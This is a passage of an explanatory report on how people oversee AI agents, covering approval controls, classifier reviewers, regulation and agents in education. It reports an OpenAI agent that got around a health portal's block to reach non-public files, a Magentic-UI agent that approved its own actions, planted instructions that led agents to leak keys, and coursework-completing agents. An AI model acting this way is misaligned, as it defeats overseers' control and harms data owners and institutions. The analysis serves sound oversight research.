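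The improvement from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second is also hard to interpret. Participants may have learned to check better, or they may have realised that the experiment contained traps, as one of them said. Real supervisors don't usually expect a trap. Four of the six tasks contained a mistake, and if Bainbridge was right about rare faults, people would do worse with an agent that failed once in a hundred tasks. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have got more attention.

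The overall rate depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the mistakes in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task. The experiment also didn't compare different degrees of autonomy, so it can't show that delegation made people worse at finding mistakes. They might have missed similar mistakes in a colleague's code.

Agents can also make mistakes other than writing wrong code. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studies what it calls delegation failures, in which an agent does a job differently from how its user expected, and argues that researchers have neglected some of the common ones. If an agent fixes the date fault on the booking website but also rewrites the payment page, its code might pass every test, and the programmer would have to notice a change she hadn't thought to look for.

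### Why single decisions are a poor guide to long runs

There is much more evidence on people who use AI for a single decision or a single piece of writing. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). It tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

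One likely reason is that people need to know when to overrule the AI, and those who are worse at the task than the AI often get this wrong. This is a reason to doubt that a human supervisor will improve on a very capable agent. But the average can't be applied directly to agents, because it comes from a comparison with the better of two ways of doing a whole task. A supervisor who stops one disastrous payment may be worth having even if she makes the agent's other work slightly worse.

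Long runs can also go wrong in ways that single decisions can't, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several. More steps give more opportunities for error. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. An agent may also save a wrong result and reuse it, causing further errors, or drift from its original goal. Restoring the files afterwards doesn't undo effects elsewhere, such as emails that customers have already read.

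Suppose the booking-site agent wrongly assumes at step 2 that every date puts the day first. It writes the new code and then the tests based on that assumption, and the tests pass. A programmer who reviews only step 5 sees code that matches its tests. To find the mistake, she has to go back to a choice that looked harmless when the agent made it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating an error and defining what is wrong as a separate problem from having the power to intervene.

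You can't tell how much review an agent needs from its success rate either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The difference in review matters because 74% of the deployed systems in a survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, relied mainly on people for evaluation.

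People may also not realise that they are supposed to step in. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what the agent could do, how to instruct it and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over. Some also hesitated to send an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". Such users may notice a problem and still not correct it, because they think the agent will handle it or fear that a correction will cause a worse one.

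### An error that took weeks to discover

In the coding experiment, somebody looked at each piece of work before handing it in, but outside the laboratory a mistake can go unseen for much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) attributes that date to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI was training its models at the time to answer questions about health data and government spending. The portal blocked the agent's request, but the agent found a way around the block.

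OpenAI learned of this in August, according to the Australian government's account in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, so the agent's action had gone undiscovered for more than six weeks. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing a general inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

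The Australian authorities had not noticed the access either. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect it. Nobody stopped the agent, but the harm appears to have been limited because the portal held aggregated figures, not individual medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

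The portal case shows how a clear warning can fail to reach a person. In the coding experiment, a failed check appeared on the participant's screen. The portal's refusal was just as clear, but it went to the agent, which treated it as an obstacle. A single case can't show how often such incidents happen, and no count includes the ones that companies never discover.

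## Which actions should need approval, and who should decide?

People miss many of an agent's mistakes, so asking them to approve more actions doesn't necessarily make the agent safer, and it takes up their time. Designers therefore have to choose which actions a person should decide on and which to control in some other way. The companies that make agents currently make most of these choices, although researchers and governments have proposed limits on them.

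### What each control can stop

| Control | What it asks of the person | Errors it can stop | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the plan | One reading before work starts | A misunderstood request or a poor method | Problems that appear only during the work |
| Approving every action | A decision at every step | In principle, any single harmful action | Whatever she approves out of habit |
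| Approving consequential actions | A few decisions | Harmful actions that the system recognises as consequential | Harmful actions that look routine |
| Pausing and taking over | Watching, and the skill to do the work | Visible drift, or steps the agent can't do | Anything that happens quickly or while she is away |
| Undo | Noticing the error later | Mistakes in files and other things that software can restore | Effects on other people |
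| Emergency stop | Watching for danger | Further harm | Harm already done |

Reviewing a plan is often worth a few minutes, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If the booking-site agent plans to put the day first on every page, the programmer can correct the plan before the agent edits any files. People also seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve an action. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were wrong.

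A system that requires approval only for consequential actions has to identify which actions those are, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. The same command can be routine or serious depending on its destination. For example, uploading code is ordinary work when it goes to a team's private repository but may be a leak when it goes to a public website.

Undo lets a person review an agent's work when it suits her. It works well for code, because programmers usually keep every earlier version of a file, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read. An emergency stop is even more limited, because it can halt an agent but can't redirect it.

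### One decision instead of ten

A person can sometimes replace a series of approvals with one decision to trust the information the actions are based on. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten things to do. Their system treats the email as untrusted, because an attacker could have written it. If the agent reads the email before the user endorses it, she must approve each of the ten actions. If she endorses the email first, the system treats it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten without asking again. This lowers the HITL load from ten to one.

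Asking the user to endorse an email, or vouch for it, would waste the user's time if the agent only has to summarise it, because no consequential action follows. PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues designed, therefore chooses between asking for endorsement and reading the email without it. They decided against a similar one-off permission to release private information, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why.

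Endorsing an email that lists ten actions is a weightier decision than approving any one of them, because it authorises them all. If the seventh is an attacker's instruction to forward the customer database, the user has authorised that too. With separate approvals, she would at least see the database and the recipient's address together, though by the seventh request she may not be reading closely. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users would say yes, so the results can't show which method stops more attacks.

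### Several controls in one product

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source agent from Microsoft that combines most of these controls. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. It asks a question if a request is unclear, then shows the user an editable list of planned steps. It starts work only when she accepts the plan. She can watch its browser, pause the agent, do some of the clicking herself and hand the job back.

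A component called the action guard decides which actions need approval. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides case by case whether approval is needed.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the agent with a simulated user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and calculation. Using GPT-4o without a user's help, the agent answered 30.3% correctly, compared with 51.9% when it could ask a simulated user who had extra information about each task. They present this as a large gain from light involvement, since the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

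The simulated user was more involved than that figure shows. It also commented on the agent's plans, and in 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer itself when the agent had none. Those tasks could in principle account for most of the 21.6-percentage-point improvement. The extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task, which a real user wouldn't usually have. When the simulated user ran on a stronger model without the extra information, accuracy was 42.6%.

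Twelve people then used the agent for an hour, ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium tickets at the same time. They often edited the plans, usually to add a personal preference. Four wanted to approve payments, and of those four, one also mentioned emails and another subscriptions. But six people thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several wanted the option to change an action as well as approve or reject it. Others wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and rerun the rest.

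The controls didn't make everyone careful. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official site to look up aquarium prices but trusted it anyway. Only five of the 12 participants said they would like to use the system frequently.

In the security tests, Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None worked against the standard version of the agent, which asked the user before taking risky actions. It also ran in a sealed-off environment without the user's passwords, so even an attack the user approved would have had little to steal. When the researchers switched off these protections, planted instructions got the agent to send out private keys and search email for login codes. The agent also logged into its own control page to approve its own actions, so an approval step is useful only if the agent can't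 operate it.

### Letting a second model approve

Many coding agents now send their routine approval requests to another AI model. Claude Code used to ask the user about each action by default, but in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review. A classifier model checks most other actions, first with a quick yes or no and then, if that raises a concern, with more careful reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue.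 After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over the decisions.

In Anthropic's tests, this version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

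An outside test found much higher error rates on such requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, in which researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich varied how precisely users described four maintenance jobs, such as cancelling a task on a server. Auto mode let through about 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The test used an earlier model than Anthropic's August results did, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on whether a command is obviously dangerous or dangerous only because the user didn't mean it.

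Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system. Its classifier can open files before deciding, because a command to run a program doesn't show what the program does. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see what the agent has read, which protects it from instructions that an attacker planted there. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. They don't report what share of dangerous actions the classifier misses, so these figures show that the system is convenient but not how much danger it stops.

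### Is the second model better than the user?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests. They may still be careful, since a careful person would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

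| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode would have stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little. In the earlier worked example, asking a reviewer was not worthwhile at any level of confidence if the reviewer caught fewer than about 22% of errors, and these testers were well below that.

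Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in the session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even the early rate was poor. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk.

The study's test was also fairly easy for the classifier. The researchers chose clearly dangerous commands, whereas an agent's own mistakes may look reasonable to a similar model. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. In a separate test of planted instructions, none of 720 attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the low rate is mostly due to the models themselves. A second check made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when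 the model had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on.

### Three actions

Whether an action needs approval should depend on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how easily a reviewer could spot it. Suppose an agent wants to edit a draft, email a customer, or permanently delete old records. The numbers are again invented. A correct action scores 10, asking for approval subtracts 2, and here the agent is 95% sure that each action is correct.

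| Action | Loss from an error | Errors the reviewer catches | Value of acting alone | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft | 4 | 90% | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Email a customer | 90 | 80% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Delete records permanently | 1,000 | 10% | −40.5 | −37.5 |
| Move records to a 30-day bin | 10 | 10% | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The agent should edit the draft without asking. The user will read the draft anyway, and she can restore the old wording.

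The email is a good candidate for approval. Nobody can take it back once the customer has read it, and a reviewer has a good chance of noticing a mistake because it is short and the recipient's name is at the top.

Deleting the records is a harder case. The reviewer may see only a command to delete everything older than a certain date, which doesn't show her that 40 of the 4,000 records belong to current customers. Although approval looks most necessary here because the potential harm is greatest, asking for it is only slightly better than deleting the records without asking, and both are much worse than leaving them alone.

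A better solution is to change the action. If the agent moves the records to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, an error does little harm as long as somebody notices the missing records within that time, so the agent doesn't need to ask. The agent could also make the request easier to check by listing the affected customers before it deletes anything. Approval works best for actions that are harmful, hard to reverse and easy to check. If an action is harmful and hard to check, designers should first try to make it reversible or remove the agent's ability to do it.

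Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would leave people with far fewer requests to read. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible. However, the sample was mostly ordinary work, and a company whose agents send emails all day would have many more requests.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think that users and companies shouldn't be able to hand over all control to an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. It argues that such an agent could override human control, and that risks to people grow as they give up more control. It argues instead for semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

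The paper considers how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. It describes some effects as mixed. For instance, an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful but may also replace workers. Other risks mostly get worse, because an agent acts on its model's mistakes and builds on them, and people who trust it too much are less likely to notice them.

The proposal depends heavily on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of levels omits the phrase and puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which, read literally, includes a coding assistant that asks permission before every command. With the phrase included, the proposal accepts an agent that writes code in a sealed environment, even if nobody supervises it. The argument is then mainly about containing agents, and the Magentic-UI agent that approved its own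 actions shows what can happen without containment.

A ban also leaves most of the question open, because the agents companies sell today usually have some constraints, and someone still has to decide how strict those should be.

### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues propose giving part of that decision to a third party. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent never operates above a particular level of autonomy. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would test the agent privately and issue a certificate stating its maximum level. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

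The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and operating environment, so a developer who changed any of these would have to renew it. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for small changes, but renewal could still be a heavy burden for products that change every few weeks. Users also add tools themselves, so a certificate might stop applying without the developer knowing.

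Settings that users can change also make certification difficult. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the product to stop asking about commands. A certificate based on the highest level an agent can reach would have to use the loosest setting, so most configurable products would get a high rating even if many customers supervised them closely. A certificate could instead cover a locked configuration, which would suit a hospital or bank better than an individual programmer.

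### Does the evidence support Anthropic's advice?

Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. It says such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits" and that governments should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

Anthropic based this advice on its February finding that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. It didn't measure whether their agents did less harm, or whether they interrupted in time to prevent it. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious mistake or hardly any.

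The August study is better evidence, because it shows that approval requests in their usual form stop few dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The figures also leave out sessions that weren't flagged, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flagged one group more readily.

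Together, these results support the advice against requiring approval for every action, but they don't show that monitoring by people is a good replacement. A tester who approves a dangerous command when the agent stops and waits for an answer seems unlikely to catch the same command as it scrolls past. A second model did well in August with no person involved.

The results are also not evidence against requiring approval for a short list of irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. The company also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

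### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act's introduction describes autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, which is close to this report's meaning. The eleven-year-old backup script falls outside the definition because it infers nothing and only follows rules a person wrote.

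The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to the "high-risk" uses it lists, regardless of how autonomous the system is. In education, these include deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive and watching for cheating in tests. A program that marks exams can therefore be high-risk even if a teacher approves every mark. An agent that repairs a booking website usually isn't high-risk, even if it works unsupervised. The Act makes exceptions for narrow tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but not for systems that profile people.

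Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

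Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of each action, so it is closer to Anthropic's position than people might expect. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exemptions, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

However, an organisation could provide all of these abilities and still have supervisors who miss most errors. Being aware of over-reliance doesn't prevent it. A regulator could address this by asking for the results of tests with planted mistakes, like those in the August study, as well as a description of the controls.

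The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched a framework on 22 January 2026 that advises organisations on how to deploy AI agents responsibly, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

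The first two parts deal most directly with approval. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* explains that organisations should choose suitable jobs for agents and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data. They should then define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. This order makes sense because an agent that can't delete records doesn't need a checkpoint for deleting them.

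The EU starts from a system's purpose, while Singapore also advises organisations to consider the actions an agent takes. An agent that answers customers' questions might not be high-risk under the EU's list, but the organisation deploying it could still require approval before it issues a refund. The organisation decides which actions need approval, so customers have no direct say, even though they may bear the loss if the agent makes a mistake.

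## How is control shared among teacher, learner and software in education?

Teachers often supervise software that someone else is using. When a pupil practises algebra on a tablet, her teacher is responsible for what she learns, and the two may want different things from the program. The pupil may want to finish before dinner, while the teacher may want her to struggle with a hard problem for a while.

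Finishing the task is also a poor measure of success in education, unlike in jobs such as repairing a booking website. A program that solves a pupil's equations for her may defeat the purpose of setting them. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) warns that completing a task with generative AI doesn't automatically lead to learning.

In education, "autonomy" can also describe teachers and learners. *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI* (2026) defines teacher autonomy as teachers' professional freedom to make decisions about learning, assessment and the tools they use. Learner autonomy is learners' corresponding freedom over their own learning. Software that runs without people doesn't necessarily reduce either. A teacher exercises her autonomy when she chooses to let a program mark spelling tests, but she loses some of it if her school buys a program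 whose decisions she can't change.

### Six levels and one algebra exercise

In a chapter for the OECD (2021), Molenaar adapted the six levels of driving automation to software that adjusts lessons to each pupil. The levels rank how much control passes from the teacher to the software. Molenaar also divided the work of adjusting lessons into detecting what pupils do, diagnosing what they know, and acting on the diagnosis.

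Suppose a pupil solves 2(*x* + 4) = 18 and gets 7 instead of 5. She probably doubled the *x* but not the 4. The table shows who would deal with this mistake at each level. Molenaar mainly specifies who controls and who monitors, so some entries are interpretation.

| Level | Who observes her work | Who diagnoses the mistake | Who chooses her next exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
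| 1. Teacher assistance | Software, which shows her answers on a dashboard | Teacher | Teacher |
| 2. Partial automation | Software, while the teacher monitors it throughout | Software | Software, because the teacher has given it this task |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software, with the teacher still monitoring | Software, which alerts the teacher if the pupil is stuck | Software, which also comments on each step, until the teacher steps in |
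| 4. High automation | Software | Software | Software, throughout algebra, with the teacher needed only in exceptional cases |
| 5. Full automation | Software | Software | Software, in every subject |

A wrong answer may be a slip by a pupil who knows the rule, or it may reflect a real misunderstanding. Cognitive Tutor, Molenaar's example for level 3, estimates which is more likely with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the software starts with a 60% probability that the pupil can multiply out brackets. It assumes that pupils who can do so still get 10% of these exercises wrong, and that pupils who can't get 20% right by luck. (These numbers are invented.) After her wrong answer, the probability that she knows the rule falls to:

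(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16%

The software would therefore give her more practice with brackets. If she had answered correctly, the probability would have risen to about 87%, and the software might have moved her on. Molenaar considers choosing what to do next the hardest step, because there is little evidence about which response works best when.

In 2021, most learning software was at levels 1 to 3. 45% of Dutch primary schools used Snappet, which chooses exercises to match each pupil's estimated ability. Molenaar thought full automation might never be appropriate in education, and noted that teachers often feel such software pushes them out of the loop. Level 3 requires the software to recognise when it needs the teacher, and many of the agents in the tests described earlier did this badly.

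The levels compare only the teacher's control with the software's, so they don't show how much control the learner has. If the software offered a learner three exercises and let her pick one, its level wouldn't change. MathSpring, an example of level 4, helps learners choose their own goals. Learners may therefore have more control at level 4 than at level 0, where the teacher can decide everything.

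*Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI* raises a different objection, that the levels cover only what happens during a lesson. A teacher might decide beforehand that software should comment on an essay's argument but not its grammar, and how detailed the comments should be. If the software then responded to every essay without her, it would look highly automated during the lesson, although she had made the main decisions.

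### Who helps to design the software?

*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reviews 108 papers on AI and data tools for education and sorts the tools along Shneiderman's two separate axes, human control and computer automation.

| Human control | Automation | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 47% | A classroom assistant whose recommendations the teacher can accept or reject |
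| High | Low | 32% | A dashboard that users set up themselves |
| Low | Low | 12% | A fixed report on a student's work |
| Low | High | 10% | Automatic essay scoring |

Nearly four fifths of the tools reviewed gave people a high level of control, but this is weak evidence about the software that schools buy. The researchers searched for terms such as "human-centred" and "co-design", and excluded studies that hadn't involved teachers, students or other people with a stake in the result. Only 9% of the papers covered a tool's launch or later monitoring.

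Students took part in 71% of the studies and teachers in 59%, but students influenced the design in only 19%, compared with 39% for teachers. In the rest, they filled in a questionnaire about a finished tool, for example, or let researchers observe them using it.

The search ended in November 2023, so the review mostly describes tools from before chatbots became common in classrooms. More recent work suggests that participation is still limited. According to *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI*, existing reviews find few cases of human-centred design, and those mostly involve people in early brainstorming. In the paper's own project, 10 teachers and 12 students gave interviews about generative AI, but only teachers attended the sessions to design a prototype. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies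 of what people need to know about AI in education and found that only a minority dealt substantially with agency.

### Chats that teachers can't see

When a student asks a chatbot for help, her teacher may not know what she asked, what answer she got, or how much of it she copied. Reading every conversation would take too long, and students who expected their teacher to read them might stop asking questions that make them look ignorant.

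*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving instructors a summary of each student's session with an AI tutor. Instructors don't see the conversation itself by default. After the session, a second AI model sorts the student's messages by whether she was planning, checking her progress or improving a solution. It then summarises what she found difficult and flags risks, such as relying on direct answers.

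Six instructors tried the dashboard for about half an hour, using records of 230 sessions from a programming class. On average, they rated it 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, 4.67 for saving time and 4.0 for trustworthiness. These ratings don't show whether the summaries were accurate. An instructor who sees only the summary can't tell if it wrongly reports that a student copied answers.

The dashboard also protects privacy only partly. It lists students by name, and a note that a student relies too much on AI may bother her more than a transcript would. In an earlier study that Alfredo and colleagues describe, half the students felt more motivated when software monitored their group meetings, and half felt intense pressure. A student who dislikes being monitored can use a chatbot the dashboard doesn't cover.

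### Agents that work for teachers

Instructure's Canvas is a website where teachers post materials and students hand in work. Half of North American students use it, according to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026). Professors can have its agent, IgniteAI, grade work, write marking criteria and build course sites.

The Martin Center's article argues against delegating too much of this work, because professors decide what students should learn by writing marking criteria and find out whether students have learned it by grading. The argument is more convincing for grading than for building a course website. A professor can easily correct a wrong deadline on the site, but if she approves grades without reading the essays, she keeps formal control while losing much of what she would have learned about her students.

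It is unclear how much teachers use such agents. The OECD reports that 37% of lower secondary teachers used AI for their work in 2024, but that figure includes much simpler uses. Palmer (2026) reports in *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* that Canvas's owner analysed the outside tools universities had connected to the platform and found no AI tool among the 100 most popular. That analysis leaves out Canvas's own agent and anything students run in their browsers.

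Institutions, teachers and students can each control use of the AI assistant in a writing platform from Turnitin, which sells software for checking students' work. FE News' *Data shows a nearly 50% drop in near-total outsourcing of student writing* reports Turnitin figures showing that 50% of institutions kept the assistant on at all times, 45% allowed it to be switched on or off, and 5% disabled it. It was always on in 73% of classes and always off in 13%, so few teachers seem to have varied the setting between assignments. Of the students with access, 66% didn't use the assistant for their assignments. Some may have wanted to do the work themselves, and others may have preferred an AI tool that their teacher couldn't see.

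### Agents that do the coursework

In February 2026, Companion.AI advertised an agent named Einstein that would log into Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* questioned whether it could do all this. By April, the Martin Center was calling Einstein defunct. However, students don't need a specialised product to automate some coursework. In 2025, Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* warned that Perplexity's Comet browser could complete some online assessments, and that the university could neither detect nor block this.

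These agents make other software's estimates of what a pupil knows less reliable. If the algebra pupil has an agent do her exercise, the tutoring program records a right answer and raises its estimate of the probability that she knows the rule from 60% to 87%. It may then give her a harder exercise, although she still doesn't know how to multiply out brackets. The teacher's dashboard would show the same false progress.

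Some colleges asked the platforms to stop the agents. In October 2025, a committee at a California college recommended asking Instructure to detect and block them, and to give administrators tools for spotting patterns of AI activity (Foothill College, 2025). Instructure has since said that it will never be able to keep agents out completely and can't control programs on a student's own device, according to *Ai agents cheating school students*.

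Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that agents are difficult to block because they log in with the student's password and click the same buttons. To the platform, this looks like ordinary student activity. Blackboard, which makes a rival platform, wants AI developers to make their agents cryptographically sign every request to a website. A platform could then recognise the agent, and each university could decide what to allow.

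This would work only for agents whose developers cooperate. When educators asked AI companies to make their agents identify themselves, the companies resisted, citing privacy and security, according to Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses*, a summary of a New York Times report. The Times also asked leading AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to write papers for students, and none refused. Mills's *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* notes that OpenAI has partnered with Instructure to offer instructors ways of using AI in their courses.

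Universities have therefore had to change what they ask students to do. An MIT committee concluded in August 2026 that AI could complete almost all of the university's written undergraduate assignments. It wanted faculty to be able to revise courses without year-long reviews (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*).

A growing number of universities discourage or ban the use of AI detectors, partly because they have led to false accusations against some students, according to The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*. One biology professor hid an instruction in an assignment telling any AI to mention the colour orange, and caught 60 of his 350 students. Current models ignore such instructions, and he has largely given up on traditional writing assignments in his lower-level classes.

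Some professors now pair written work with oral exams. Holding exams in a supervised room prevents an agent from taking them, but some students can't attend in person. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from California's online college network, warns that a return to in-person exams would disadvantage working adults, students with disabilities and those who depend on online courses. Exams can also be monitored remotely, though the EU classifies software for this as high-risk.

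Another approach is to record how a student writes. In November 2026, Blackboard (2026) promoted Cursive, a tool that analyses editing and time spent writing, and lets teachers replay the writing process. The analysis runs on the student's device to protect her privacy. The announcement gives no error rates, and a record of careful typing can't rule out that the student took the ideas from a chatbot on her phone.

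### Should the teacher or the learner have more control?

Teachers know what a course is for and what comes next, and can often see that a pupil is upset or bored. Learners are less able to choose what to practise, because they may not know what they have misunderstood. The algebra pupil thinks 7 is the right answer, so she has no reason to ask for more exercises with brackets. Hossain and colleagues therefore want teachers to keep control of important decisions, even when software does much of the work. If teachers don't have that control, it may go to the company that wrote the software rather than to the learner.

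The main argument for giving learners more control is that they have to learn to use it. Molenaar's chapter describes setting goals and monitoring one's own progress as skills people need throughout their lives. A pupil whose teacher or tablet always picks the next exercise gets little practice in either. Learners also have interests that teachers don't fully share, such as being able to ask a basic question in private. Alfredo and colleagues recommend actively involving students in deciding how to balance human control and automation.

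Einstein's founder, Advait Paliwal, argued that education would have to adapt to AI as it did to calculators and Google. Courses do have to change, but the comparison with calculators is weak. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas Companion.AI told customers they could set Einstein up and "forget about it".

Teacher control seems a sensible default for young children, and the case for learner control is stronger in adult education. At any age, though, who should have control also depends on the decision. The algebra pupil could safely choose her own exercises, perhaps from a short list, because if one is too easy she loses only a few minutes and her teacher can suggest another tomorrow. Grades and qualifications are different because other people rely on them. A nursing student who lets an agent do her practice questions mostly harms herself, but if it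 also takes her exams, she may go on to harm patients.

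## When should a teacher or tutor step in, and does it help learning?

A teacher who controls a lesson still has to decide when to step in. A correct answer from a person almost always helps a coding agent that lacks information, provided it is worth the interruption, but in teaching it can come too soon. If the algebra pupil's teacher immediately tells her to double the 4 in 2(*x* + 4) = 18, she will get this exercise right but may not recognise the rule in the next one. If nobody says anything, she may repeat the mistake all evening.

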